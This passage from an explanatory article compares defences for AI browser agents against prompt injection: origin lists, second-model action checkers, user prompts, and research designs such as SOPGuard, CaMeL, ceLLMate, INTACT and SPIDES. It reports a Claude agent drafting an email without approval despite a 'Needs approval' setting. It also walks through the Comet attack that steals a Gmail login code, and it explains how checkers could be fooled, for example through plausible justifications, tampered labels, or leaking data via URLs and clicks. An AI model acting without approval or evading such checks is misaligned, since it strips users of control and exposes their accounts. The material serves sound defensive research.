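If an advertisement or other frame comes from an origin on neither list, Chrome does not send its content to the model. The agent can pass data only to read-writable origins.

The planner, the model that reads pages and plans the next step, can propose a new origin but cannot add it to a list. A separate gating function, which receives no web content, decides whether the origin is relevant to the user's task. Chrome runs the same kind of check when a page itself sends the browser to a new origin, which should help against redirects to Gmail like those in Trail of Bits' audit. If the model writes a web address itself, ordinary program code allows only known public addresses, much like OpenAI's check.

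Summarizing a Reddit thread requires access only to Reddit, so the Comet theft should fail in Chrome when the agent tries to open Perplexity's account page or, if that isn't blocked, Gmail. Under the full design, Reddit should also be read-only for this task, which would prevent the agent from posting the reply.

Google's first version did not include the full design. Parker explains that it tracked only the read-writable list, so it is unclear how far Chrome limited what the agent could read. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests about two months later, Chrome with Gemini read frames from other origins. Chrome may not yet have been restricting reading, or the gating function may have classified those frames as relevant.

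In *Future Mode Part 2*, an article for businesses, Berschadski (2026) wrote in August that Chrome limits the agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task", but did not say whether Chrome now uses both lists.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider it unclear how Chrome determines relevance and how well that process withstands malicious input. The gating function does not read the page, but it responds to proposals from a planner that does. If an injection led the planner to treat part of an article as stored in the user's mailbox, the planner might propose Gmail for a reason that sounded relevant.

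Some tasks also require a sensitive site. If the user asks the agent to summarise a Reddit thread and email the result to a colleague, both Reddit and Gmail are relevant. The agent could then read a login code in Gmail and post it on Reddit without leaving the approved origins. It could not request the code from Perplexity, which would still be off the list, but an attacker who knew the user's email address could do so from another computer. The lists also do not help when an attack stays on one origin, as in Trail of Bits' theft of Instagram messages.

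### A second model that checks each action

Brave and Google both use a second model to compare the agent's proposed actions with the user's request. Brave's alignment checker receives the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and the first model's response. Google's User Alignment Critic receives only a description of the proposed action, without the page's unfiltered content.

Both companies withhold the page from the second model because an injection that manipulates the first could otherwise manipulate it too. This leaves the second model with less information, but Parker argues that its task is also simpler, since it only has to approve or reject an action.

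The Comet attack should have been easy for either checker to catch, because the user wanted a summary of a Reddit thread and the agent's first proposal would have been to open an account page on Perplexity. If the checker had missed that, it could still have caught the attack at the login form, at Gmail or at the reply.

A harmful action is harder to recognise when the injection provides a plausible reason for it. In Brave's test of Tabstack, the agent wrote, before it opened the attacker's form, that the page had directed it to another page for the summary. A checker that received the user's request and this explanation might well have approved the action. The Trail of Bits attack that presented the user's mail as a missing piece of an article would pose the same problem.

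Withholding the page also does not fully isolate the checker. When the agent is about to post a comment, the checker needs the comment's text to tell an ordinary reply from one that contains a login code. But an injection may have influenced that text, and an attacker could use it to give the checker instructions. Brave acknowledges that a malicious page can attack the checker through the first model's output. Google's critic should be less exposed because it receives only metadata, but Parker does not specify whether the metadata include the text that the agent would enter.

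When the second model objects, Brave warns the user and asks for explicit permission. Chrome blocks the action and tells the planner to find another approach, and the planner can return control to the user after repeated failures. Retrying is useful if the agent has made a mistake, but if an injection has taken control of the planner, a retry also gives it another chance to describe the same action in a more acceptable way.

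Neither Brave's post nor Parker's gives figures for how often the checker misses harmful actions or rejects harmless ones, so it is difficult to say how much protection these models add.

### Asking the user

A browser can also ask the user to approve an action. Page content cannot operate the browser's own buttons, so this check can work even if an injection succeeds against every model involved. Products differ greatly in when they ask for approval. The table combines Google's and Brave's descriptions of their own products with Michael and Roesner's tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's products. The tests covered chatbots and desktop agents but not the companies' Chrome extensions.

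| Product | When it asks for approval |
|---|---|
| Chrome's agent | Before it opens certain sensitive sites, signs in with a saved password, makes a purchase or sends a message |
| Brave AI browsing | When the alignment checker flags an action |
| Claude chatbot | For tools set to "Needs approval", but not always |
| Codex | By default; the user can have a model review actions instead |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Before every action that requires a permission |
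| ChatGPT, agent mode | Never, in Michael and Roesner's tests |

Two of Chrome's triggers for asking the user to confirm an action would probably not have applied to the Comet theft. Parker's examples of sensitive sites are those for banking transactions and personal medical information, and the agent logged in with an emailed code, not a saved password. The reply on Reddit should have triggered a confirmation request, because Chrome's agent is supposed to pause before sending messages. If that request had shown the text of the reply, the user would have seen their own email address and a login code, which would have looked very strange after asking for a summary.

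Parker writes only that the agent "will try to" pause before purchases, messages and other consequential actions. An attacker can also avoid the pause for messages by having the agent send the code in a web address, in which case Chrome has to rely on its other controls. The check on sensitive sites is more dependable because Chrome compares the address with a fixed list.

An agent may act without approval even when the user has set a tool to require it. In Michael and Roesner's tests, Claude created an email draft without asking, although the user had selected "Needs approval" for that tool. Claude's stated reason was that it had inferred permission from the user's request. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users could prevent this only by blocking the tool.

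Permissions can also last longer than users expect. Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to withdraw Claude Cowork's access to a folder once a user had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions kept it if the user returned to them.

Prompting users more often is not necessarily safer. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite three studies from 2007 to 2010 of website security indicators, phishing warnings and Windows administrator prompts. They conclude that people do not reliably notice or act on warnings, and that repeated prompts cause fatigue and less secure behaviour. Michael and Roesner similarly cite evidence that people grant too many permissions when they feel overwhelmed by requests.

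These studies are old and did not involve AI agents, so they cannot show how often someone would approve a theft like the one on Comet. But prompts from an agent could easily cause more fatigue than ordinary security warnings. People use an agent to avoid paying attention to every step, and almost all the actions they have to approve are harmless.

Brave does not ask for permission on each new site because, it argues, repeated prompts with little context teach people to ignore warnings. A prompt asking whether to allow the agent on Gmail, for example, does not tell the user what the agent would do there or why. Codex's Chrome extension does ask about each new site by default. In the Comet attack, it would have asked about Perplexity and again about Gmail. Users might have become suspicious if they rarely saw such prompts, but perhaps not if they had already approved twenty that day.

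Brave's approach shows the user fewer prompts but depends more on the alignment checker. If the checker misclassifies a harmful action as normal, the user gets no warning.

Researchers have proposed ways to reduce the number of prompts without leaving the decision to a model. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals for letting users control an agent's permissions. None fully achieved all three properties they looked for: little effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and predictable enforcement. The commercial agents mostly made users choose between frequent prompts and automatic review by a model they could not easily inspect or control.

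### Whether to use AI browsers now

Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend in their paper that users avoid AI browsers until developers design better security for them. On their web page for the public, last updated in April 2026, they only advise caution, and they rate Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited but more secure. In a University of Washington article, Kohlbrenner says that browser agents "aren't ready for the public" and that even fairly knowledgeable users should not trust them with a browser that contains their logins.

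ERNW published its attack on Firefox two months after that update. The attack suggests that even a limited browser can expose a login code if the user has connected its chatbot to their email, so it is also worth checking which accounts the chatbot can reach before using a summary button.

The companies do not claim that their agents are safe from prompt injection. Anthropic states that "No browser agent is immune", and Brave describes agentic browsing as inherently dangerous. They justify releasing these products by arguing that several imperfect safeguards can together make attacks difficult and expensive, and that public testing helps find the remaining weaknesses. Google continually tests Chrome with automated attacks, prioritizing those that use social media posts or advertisements and those that could leak credentials. It can send fixes quickly through automatic updates, and it pays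 outside researchers up to $20,000 for serious flaws. Brave has doubled its usual rewards during the test period.

Layered safeguards work best when they fail for different reasons. If three safeguards each missed one attack in ten, and their failures were independent, one attack in 1,000 would get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Some of Chrome's safeguards are probably not independent, because a variant of the User Alignment Critic determines whether a new origin is relevant. An injection that makes a visit to the mailbox look like part of the task could therefore get past both the origin check and the critic.

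Roesner attributes the rapid release of AI browsers to competitive pressure and says it is still an open question how to make them safe. The case for releasing them is stronger when the agent starts without the user's logins, as in Brave, because a mistake by the model exposes much less. It is weaker when the agent can use the mailbox by default and the user only wants a summary, since summarising a public page requires no account access. People who want an agent for other tasks can get much of the same protection by running it in a separate browser profile and never signing in to their email there.

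## Tracking where data came from before it is sent

A browser could let its agent read the user's mail and still protect a login code by stopping the code from leaving Gmail. To do that, the browser has to know that the code came from Gmail. Information flow control is a family of methods for tracking where data came from. The software labels each piece of data with its source, copies the label to anything made from that data, and checks the label before sending anything out. Computer scientists have worked on the idea since the 1970s.

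### One list of origins for the whole chat

Trail of Bits proposes a very simple version. The browser keeps a list of the origins of all the pages and attachments that the agent has loaded in the current chat, and counts each file as a separate origin. The list determines where the agent may send requests:

- if the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere;
- if it contains one origin, the agent may send requests only to that origin;
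- if it contains several origins, the agent may not send any requests.

The last case is so strict because nobody can tell which of the origins influenced the model's output.

In the Comet attack, the agent had loaded one page, so the list would have contained only Reddit. The browser would have refused the agent's next step, opening the account page on Perplexity, because that page is on a different origin. The theft would have ended before the agent learned the user's email address.

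The rule would also have helped in the audit of Comet, where the attacker's site redirected the agent to Gmail. The agent might still have reached the mailbox, because the first request went to the attacker's own site, which the rule allows. But if the browser then added Gmail to the list of origins, the list would contain two, and the agent could no longer send the emails anywhere. The rule does less to prevent the theft of Instagram messages, because the agent could still send the data through Instagram's own chat.

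Many legitimate tasks would fail too. If a user asks for the price of a laptop at two shops, the agent can read the first shop's page but cannot open the second's. It also cannot copy a hotel booking from Gmail to Google Calendar, because `mail.google.com` and `calendar.google.com` are different origins. Web searches are harder still to handle because the results combine text from many sites. Trail of Bits would allow a search only while the list is empty and would treat the results as coming from several origins. Taken literally, this rule lets an agent search the web but not open any of the results.

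Trail of Bits lists the rule as an idea that needs more research and gives no test results for it. The rule is far too strict for a general agent, but a browser could apply it only to summaries. Summarising an open page rarely requires visiting another site, so the user would lose very little.

### Labels for each piece of data

SOPGuard, the defence that Wang and colleagues built into the BrowserOS browser, labels each piece of data separately with the origin of the page it came from. An agent can therefore read several sites and still write to one of them, as long as the text it writes did not come from the others. Nobody has to write rules for individual websites.

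SOPGuard keeps a database alongside the agent's history. Each entry has four parts:

- an identifier;
- the content, such as the text of a page;
- an origin set, which lists the origins that the content came from;
- a dependency set, which lists the earlier entries that the agent used to produce the content.

When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard adds an entry with the page's content, its origin and an empty dependency set. When the agent produces a response, SOPGuard prompts the model to list the new pieces of data in it and the earlier entries each one came from. Those earlier entries form the new piece's dependency set, and its origin set is the union of their origin sets. For example, a total that the agent calculates from a bank statement and a shop receipt carries the origins of both the bank and the shop.

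SOPGuard could avoid asking the model by labeling each new piece of data with every origin in the history. That would cause many false alarms, because the agent would need permission to write a harmless comment on one site after reading an unrelated page on another.

Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard searches the database for that text. If there is no matching entry, it prompts the model to identify which entries the text came from. It then compares the text's origins with the page's origin. If any differ, SOPGuard pauses the action and shows the user a pop-up that names the origins, with buttons to approve or deny the transfer.

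### A code on its way from Gmail to Reddit

Suppose Comet had used SOPGuard, and the agent had reached the last step of Brave's attack with the code 442917. The database might have contained the entries below. The table gives only host names because all the pages use https and the same port.

| Identifier | Content | Origin set | Dependency set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Reddit thread | `www.reddit.com` | Empty |
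| 2 | Perplexity's account page | `perplexity.ai` | Empty |
| 3 | The user's email address | `perplexity.ai` | 2 |
| 4 | Perplexity's email, open in Gmail | `mail.google.com` | Empty |
| 5 | The code 442917 | `mail.google.com` | 4 |
| 6 | A reply with the address and the code | `perplexity.ai`, `mail.google.com` | 3, 5 |

The reply inherits the origins of entries 3 and 5. The agent is about to type it into a page at `www.reddit.com`, which matches neither origin, so SOPGuard stops and asks the user. Someone who had only asked for a summary would see that the agent was about to post data from their mailbox to Reddit.

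SOPGuard would probably have interrupted the attack even earlier. The agent read the email address at `perplexity.ai` and typed it into a login form at `perplexity.ai.`, which is a different origin. The extra dot that got the attacker a login form would also have triggered a warning pop-up. But the pop-up would have shown two almost identical names, so many users would probably have approved the transfer.

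### Test results for SOPGuard

When Wang and colleagues tested BrowserOS on SOPBench, it often leaked private data. Adding SOPGuard reduced the leak rate to zero, with or without injected instructions. But the researchers do not count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it, so the result shows that SOPGuard caught the transfers, not that real users would have refused them.

The researchers detected no loss of utility from SOPGuard. They ran BrowserOS with and without it on three general benchmarks for web agents, using three models and repeating each test five times. The average score never changed by more than 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Both versions also completed all 100 further tasks on harmless pages from different sites. SOPGuard increased the running time by 2.07% to 5.79%, and its additional model calls cost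 money.

The researchers measured how accurately the models inferred labels by comparing each inferred set of origins with the correct one. The score is the number of origins in both sets divided by the number in either. If the correct set is Gmail and Perplexity but the model lists only Gmail, the score is 0.5. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955 with data from two to ten origins. The weaker GPT-5.4-mini stayed above 0.9 with up to eight origins.

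Some labelling errors are harmless. If SOPGuard labels the reply in the example with Gmail but omits Perplexity, it still stops the reply from being sent to Reddit. Losing every label except Reddit is dangerous, because the reply would then look like text that had never left the site. The average score does not show how often the dangerous error happens.

### How a transfer could get past SOPGuard

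The model that infers the labels also processes the attacker's text. An injection could therefore make the agent leak a secret and also cause the secret to be labeled as coming from the current page. Wang and colleagues tried this in 100 test cases. Handwritten injections hardly increased the leak rate. An automated search increased it slightly but needed many more attempts. The attack is difficult because one injection has to do both, and because SOPGuard doesn't use the model if the exact text is already in the database.

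An attack like the one on Comet might have a better chance. In these tests, the agent handled the private data before it opened the malicious page, so the injection could not affect labels it had already assigned. Comet's agent read the malicious comment first, so the injection would have been in its context while it labelled the data from Perplexity and Gmail. An attacker could also have the agent write the code in words, so it no longer matched the entry in the database. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks might target earlier labels, but they did not test this.

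Web addresses are a more basic gap. SOPGuard runs its check when the agent uses a tool that enters text into a page, and compares the text with the origin of that page. Wang and colleagues do not describe any check on addresses that the agent opens, and none of their attacks sends data this way. As described, SOPGuard would stop the agent from posting the code in a Reddit reply but could miss the same code in an address on the attacker's server.

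Developers could close this gap by comparing the origins of the data in an address with the address's destination. But the agent could still spell out the code by clicking a series of links, because it would enter no text for SOPGuard to look up.

Even when SOPGuard detects a transfer, the user makes the final decision, and people who see many prompts tend to approve them without much thought.

### A plan made before the agent reads the page

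CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans what to do. This planner receives only the user's request and writes its plan as a short program. A second model reads web pages and other untrusted data but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the plan and stores the second model's answers without passing them to the planner.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how CaMeL tracks data. CaMeL records where each stored value came from and who may read it. Before using a tool, it runs security policies, which are small Python functions that can block the action. For example, a policy can stop the agent from emailing a confidential document to someone not allowed to read it. Someone has to write these policies, presumably the agent's developer or a company's administrator.

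A plan for summarising a page needs only three steps: get the page, have the second model summarise it, and show the result to the user. Injected text could make the summary false, but it could not add a step that opens Gmail. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that if a plan has several branches, untrusted data can still influence which one the software follows.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark and completed a comparable share of tasks. But the agents in AgentDojo use tools with a fixed purpose, such as sending an email. In a browser, a click might open a link or delete an account, and the planner has to choose the clicks without seeing the page.

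*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes a branch for each thing that might appear, such as a cookie banner or a login page. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo.

This protection made the agents much less capable. Of 109 tasks that an unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the protected version completed 31 (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) within five attempts. Success depended mostly on the planner, so newer models would probably do better.

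Foerster and colleagues also found a way to exploit the branches. Plans for web tasks usually include a step for closing cookie banners, so a fake banner inside an advertisement could lead the agent to the attacker's site. Additional checks by other models did not reliably prevent this.

Their version also leaves out CaMeL's policies on data, because a policy can't easily refer to a click that has no fixed meaning. It therefore protects the plan but not the data that pass through it. If the user asks the agent to read an email and post an answer online, the plan contains both steps, and the agent could copy a login code from the email into the post.

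### Rules for the requests that reach a website

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) checks the requests that clicks cause, because the clicks themselves are ambiguous. The browser normally has to send the website a request before anything changes in the user's account, and each kind of request has a recognisable form. The website's developers publish a map that matches requests to actions, such as viewing a shopping cart or placing an order. They or another trusted party, such as an employer's IT department, then write policies for these actions. One policy might allow orders only below a certain amount.

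When the user gives the agent a task, a model chooses the policies the task needs. The model sees only the task and the available policies, so a web page cannot influence the choice. After the user confirms the chosen policies, a browser extension blocks every request they do not allow.

For a summary of a Reddit thread, the agent would need permission only to read Reddit. The extension would have blocked Perplexity's account page, Gmail, the reply on Reddit and any address on an attacker's server. But in the published design, ceLLMate grants no access if the task does not name a site, so the user would have to mention Reddit rather than just ask the agent to "summarise this page".

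In the researchers' tests, three models chose the right policies for at least 94% of tasks in each category. To test security, they assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent. They wrote 12 scripts that carried out attacks on GitLab, a site for programmers, such as deleting a project or creating an access token. ceLLMate blocked all 12. It made a series of page visits take 7.25% to 15% longer, depending on the size of the map. The researchers did not measure how many ordinary tasks an agent could complete under these policies.

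ceLLMate controls access but does not track data. If a task requires both Gmail and Reddit, the policies may allow the agent to read an email and post a comment, and the extension does not examine what the comment contains. The maps also take work. Meng and colleagues wrote one by hand for 51 GitLab functions, and developers would have to update such a map whenever the relevant parts of their site changed.

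### One page element at a time

INTACT, which Iqbal proposed in October 2026, works without help from websites. It uses the meaning that browsers already give to the parts of a page, such as the fact that a link can open another page but a paragraph cannot. INTACT also records which company's script created or changed each element.

The planning model receives one element at a time, without the text of any others, along with the user's request and a list of the actions it has chosen so far. Program code then allows only the actions that the element supports, and prompts the user before acting on anything from a third party. If a paragraph contains instructions to click a button elsewhere, the model can only choose an action for that paragraph, which has nothing to click.

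Iqbal tested INTACT on copies of 1,091 real web pages, each with one attack. Iqbal told the model to obey any injected text, so the test did not depend on the model's ability to resist. Iqbal compared INTACT with a conventional planner that reads the whole page at once.

| What the injected text asked for | Attacks that worked on the conventional planner | Attacks that got through INTACT's planner |
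|---|---|---|
| An action on another element | 404 of 545 | 8 of 545 |
| Data from the page, typed into the attacker's own field | 393 of 546 | 132 of 546 |
| Total | 797 of 1,091 (73.1%) | 140 of 1,091 (12.8%) |

The 140 attacks that got through INTACT's planner could at most trigger a request for the user's consent. In most of the 132 cases involving the attacker's own field, the planner only proposed clicking a "Continue" button. It never copied the data, because it had no access to them when choosing how to handle the field. Harmless tasks would rarely have triggered a consent request, since only 112 of the 1,091 involved a third-party element.

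The loss of utility was modest, though the measurement is rough. A model acting as judge found the conventional plan suitable and INTACT's unsuitable on 3.7% of tasks. But it could not reach a verdict on about a third of each planner's plans, and Iqbal did not run any of the plans. Median planning time also rose from 2.5 seconds to 83. Iqbal estimates that making the model calls in parallel would reduce this to about 12.5 seconds.

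INTACT is less suited to the Comet attack than these results suggest. It treats anything a website's own servers deliver as trusted, which would normally include comments on Reddit. A plain-text comment still could not make the agent click anything, but the agent could follow a link in the comment without asking the user. Iqbal also excludes attacks that span several pages, such as the Comet attack. Every task in the test ended with an action on the page, so none was a summary, which requires a model to read many elements together.

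### Labels from the websites themselves

An origin is often too broad a label. A page on Reddit can contain Reddit's own buttons, comments from strangers and the user's private messages, all from one origin. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that website operators label the individual elements of their pages. One label shows whether the operator vouches for the content, and another lists who may read it. The user lists the sites whose labels the browser should trust, and everything on other sites counts as untrusted.

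SPIDES replaces untrusted or private text with placeholders before the agent sees the page. The agent can pass a placeholder to a second model that has no tools, and the user can see that model's answer. This works well for summaries because the agent can deliver one without reading the hidden comment.

If the agent reveals an untrusted comment, SPIDES treats the agent's whole context as untrusted for the rest of the task. The agent then needs the user's approval to open or click anything on a trusted site, which would include Gmail and Perplexity if the user had listed them as trusted.

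Unlike SOPGuard as described, SPIDES also treats opening a web address as a way of sending data. Its check considers everything the agent has read, rather than searching the outgoing text for a secret. If the agent had revealed both the malicious comment and a private login code, it would need approval to click a link on the attacker's site. SPIDES could therefore stop an agent from spelling out a code through a series of clicks.

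Zverev and colleagues compared several defences on 28 made-up websites, using 56 attacks and five models. They assumed that the attacker could choose the output of any model that had read untrusted text. Under this assumption, 53.2% to 73.2% of the attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model, and none succeeded against SPIDES. SOPGuard failed because it does not check transfers within one site, or harmful actions that move no data between sites. These are worst-case figures, so they don't measure how often a real injection would work.

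SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks. With two of the five models, it did better than every other version tested, including the unprotected agent. However, it needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. The researchers also assumed that the user could always recognise an unsafe request.

It is unclear whether websites would supply the labels. Zverev and colleagues compare the work to adding accessibility information, which many sites already provide. Iqbal is more sceptical, because websites have been slow to adopt even established security features, and third-party scripts change pages in ways that site owners cannot label in advance. Reddit comments should be easier to label, since Reddit can identify the text its users wrote.

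SPIDES treats any unlabelled content on a trusted site as trustworthy and public, which could be dangerous. If a user added Gmail to the trusted list before Google had labelled its pages, SPIDES would treat a login code in the mailbox as text that anyone may read.
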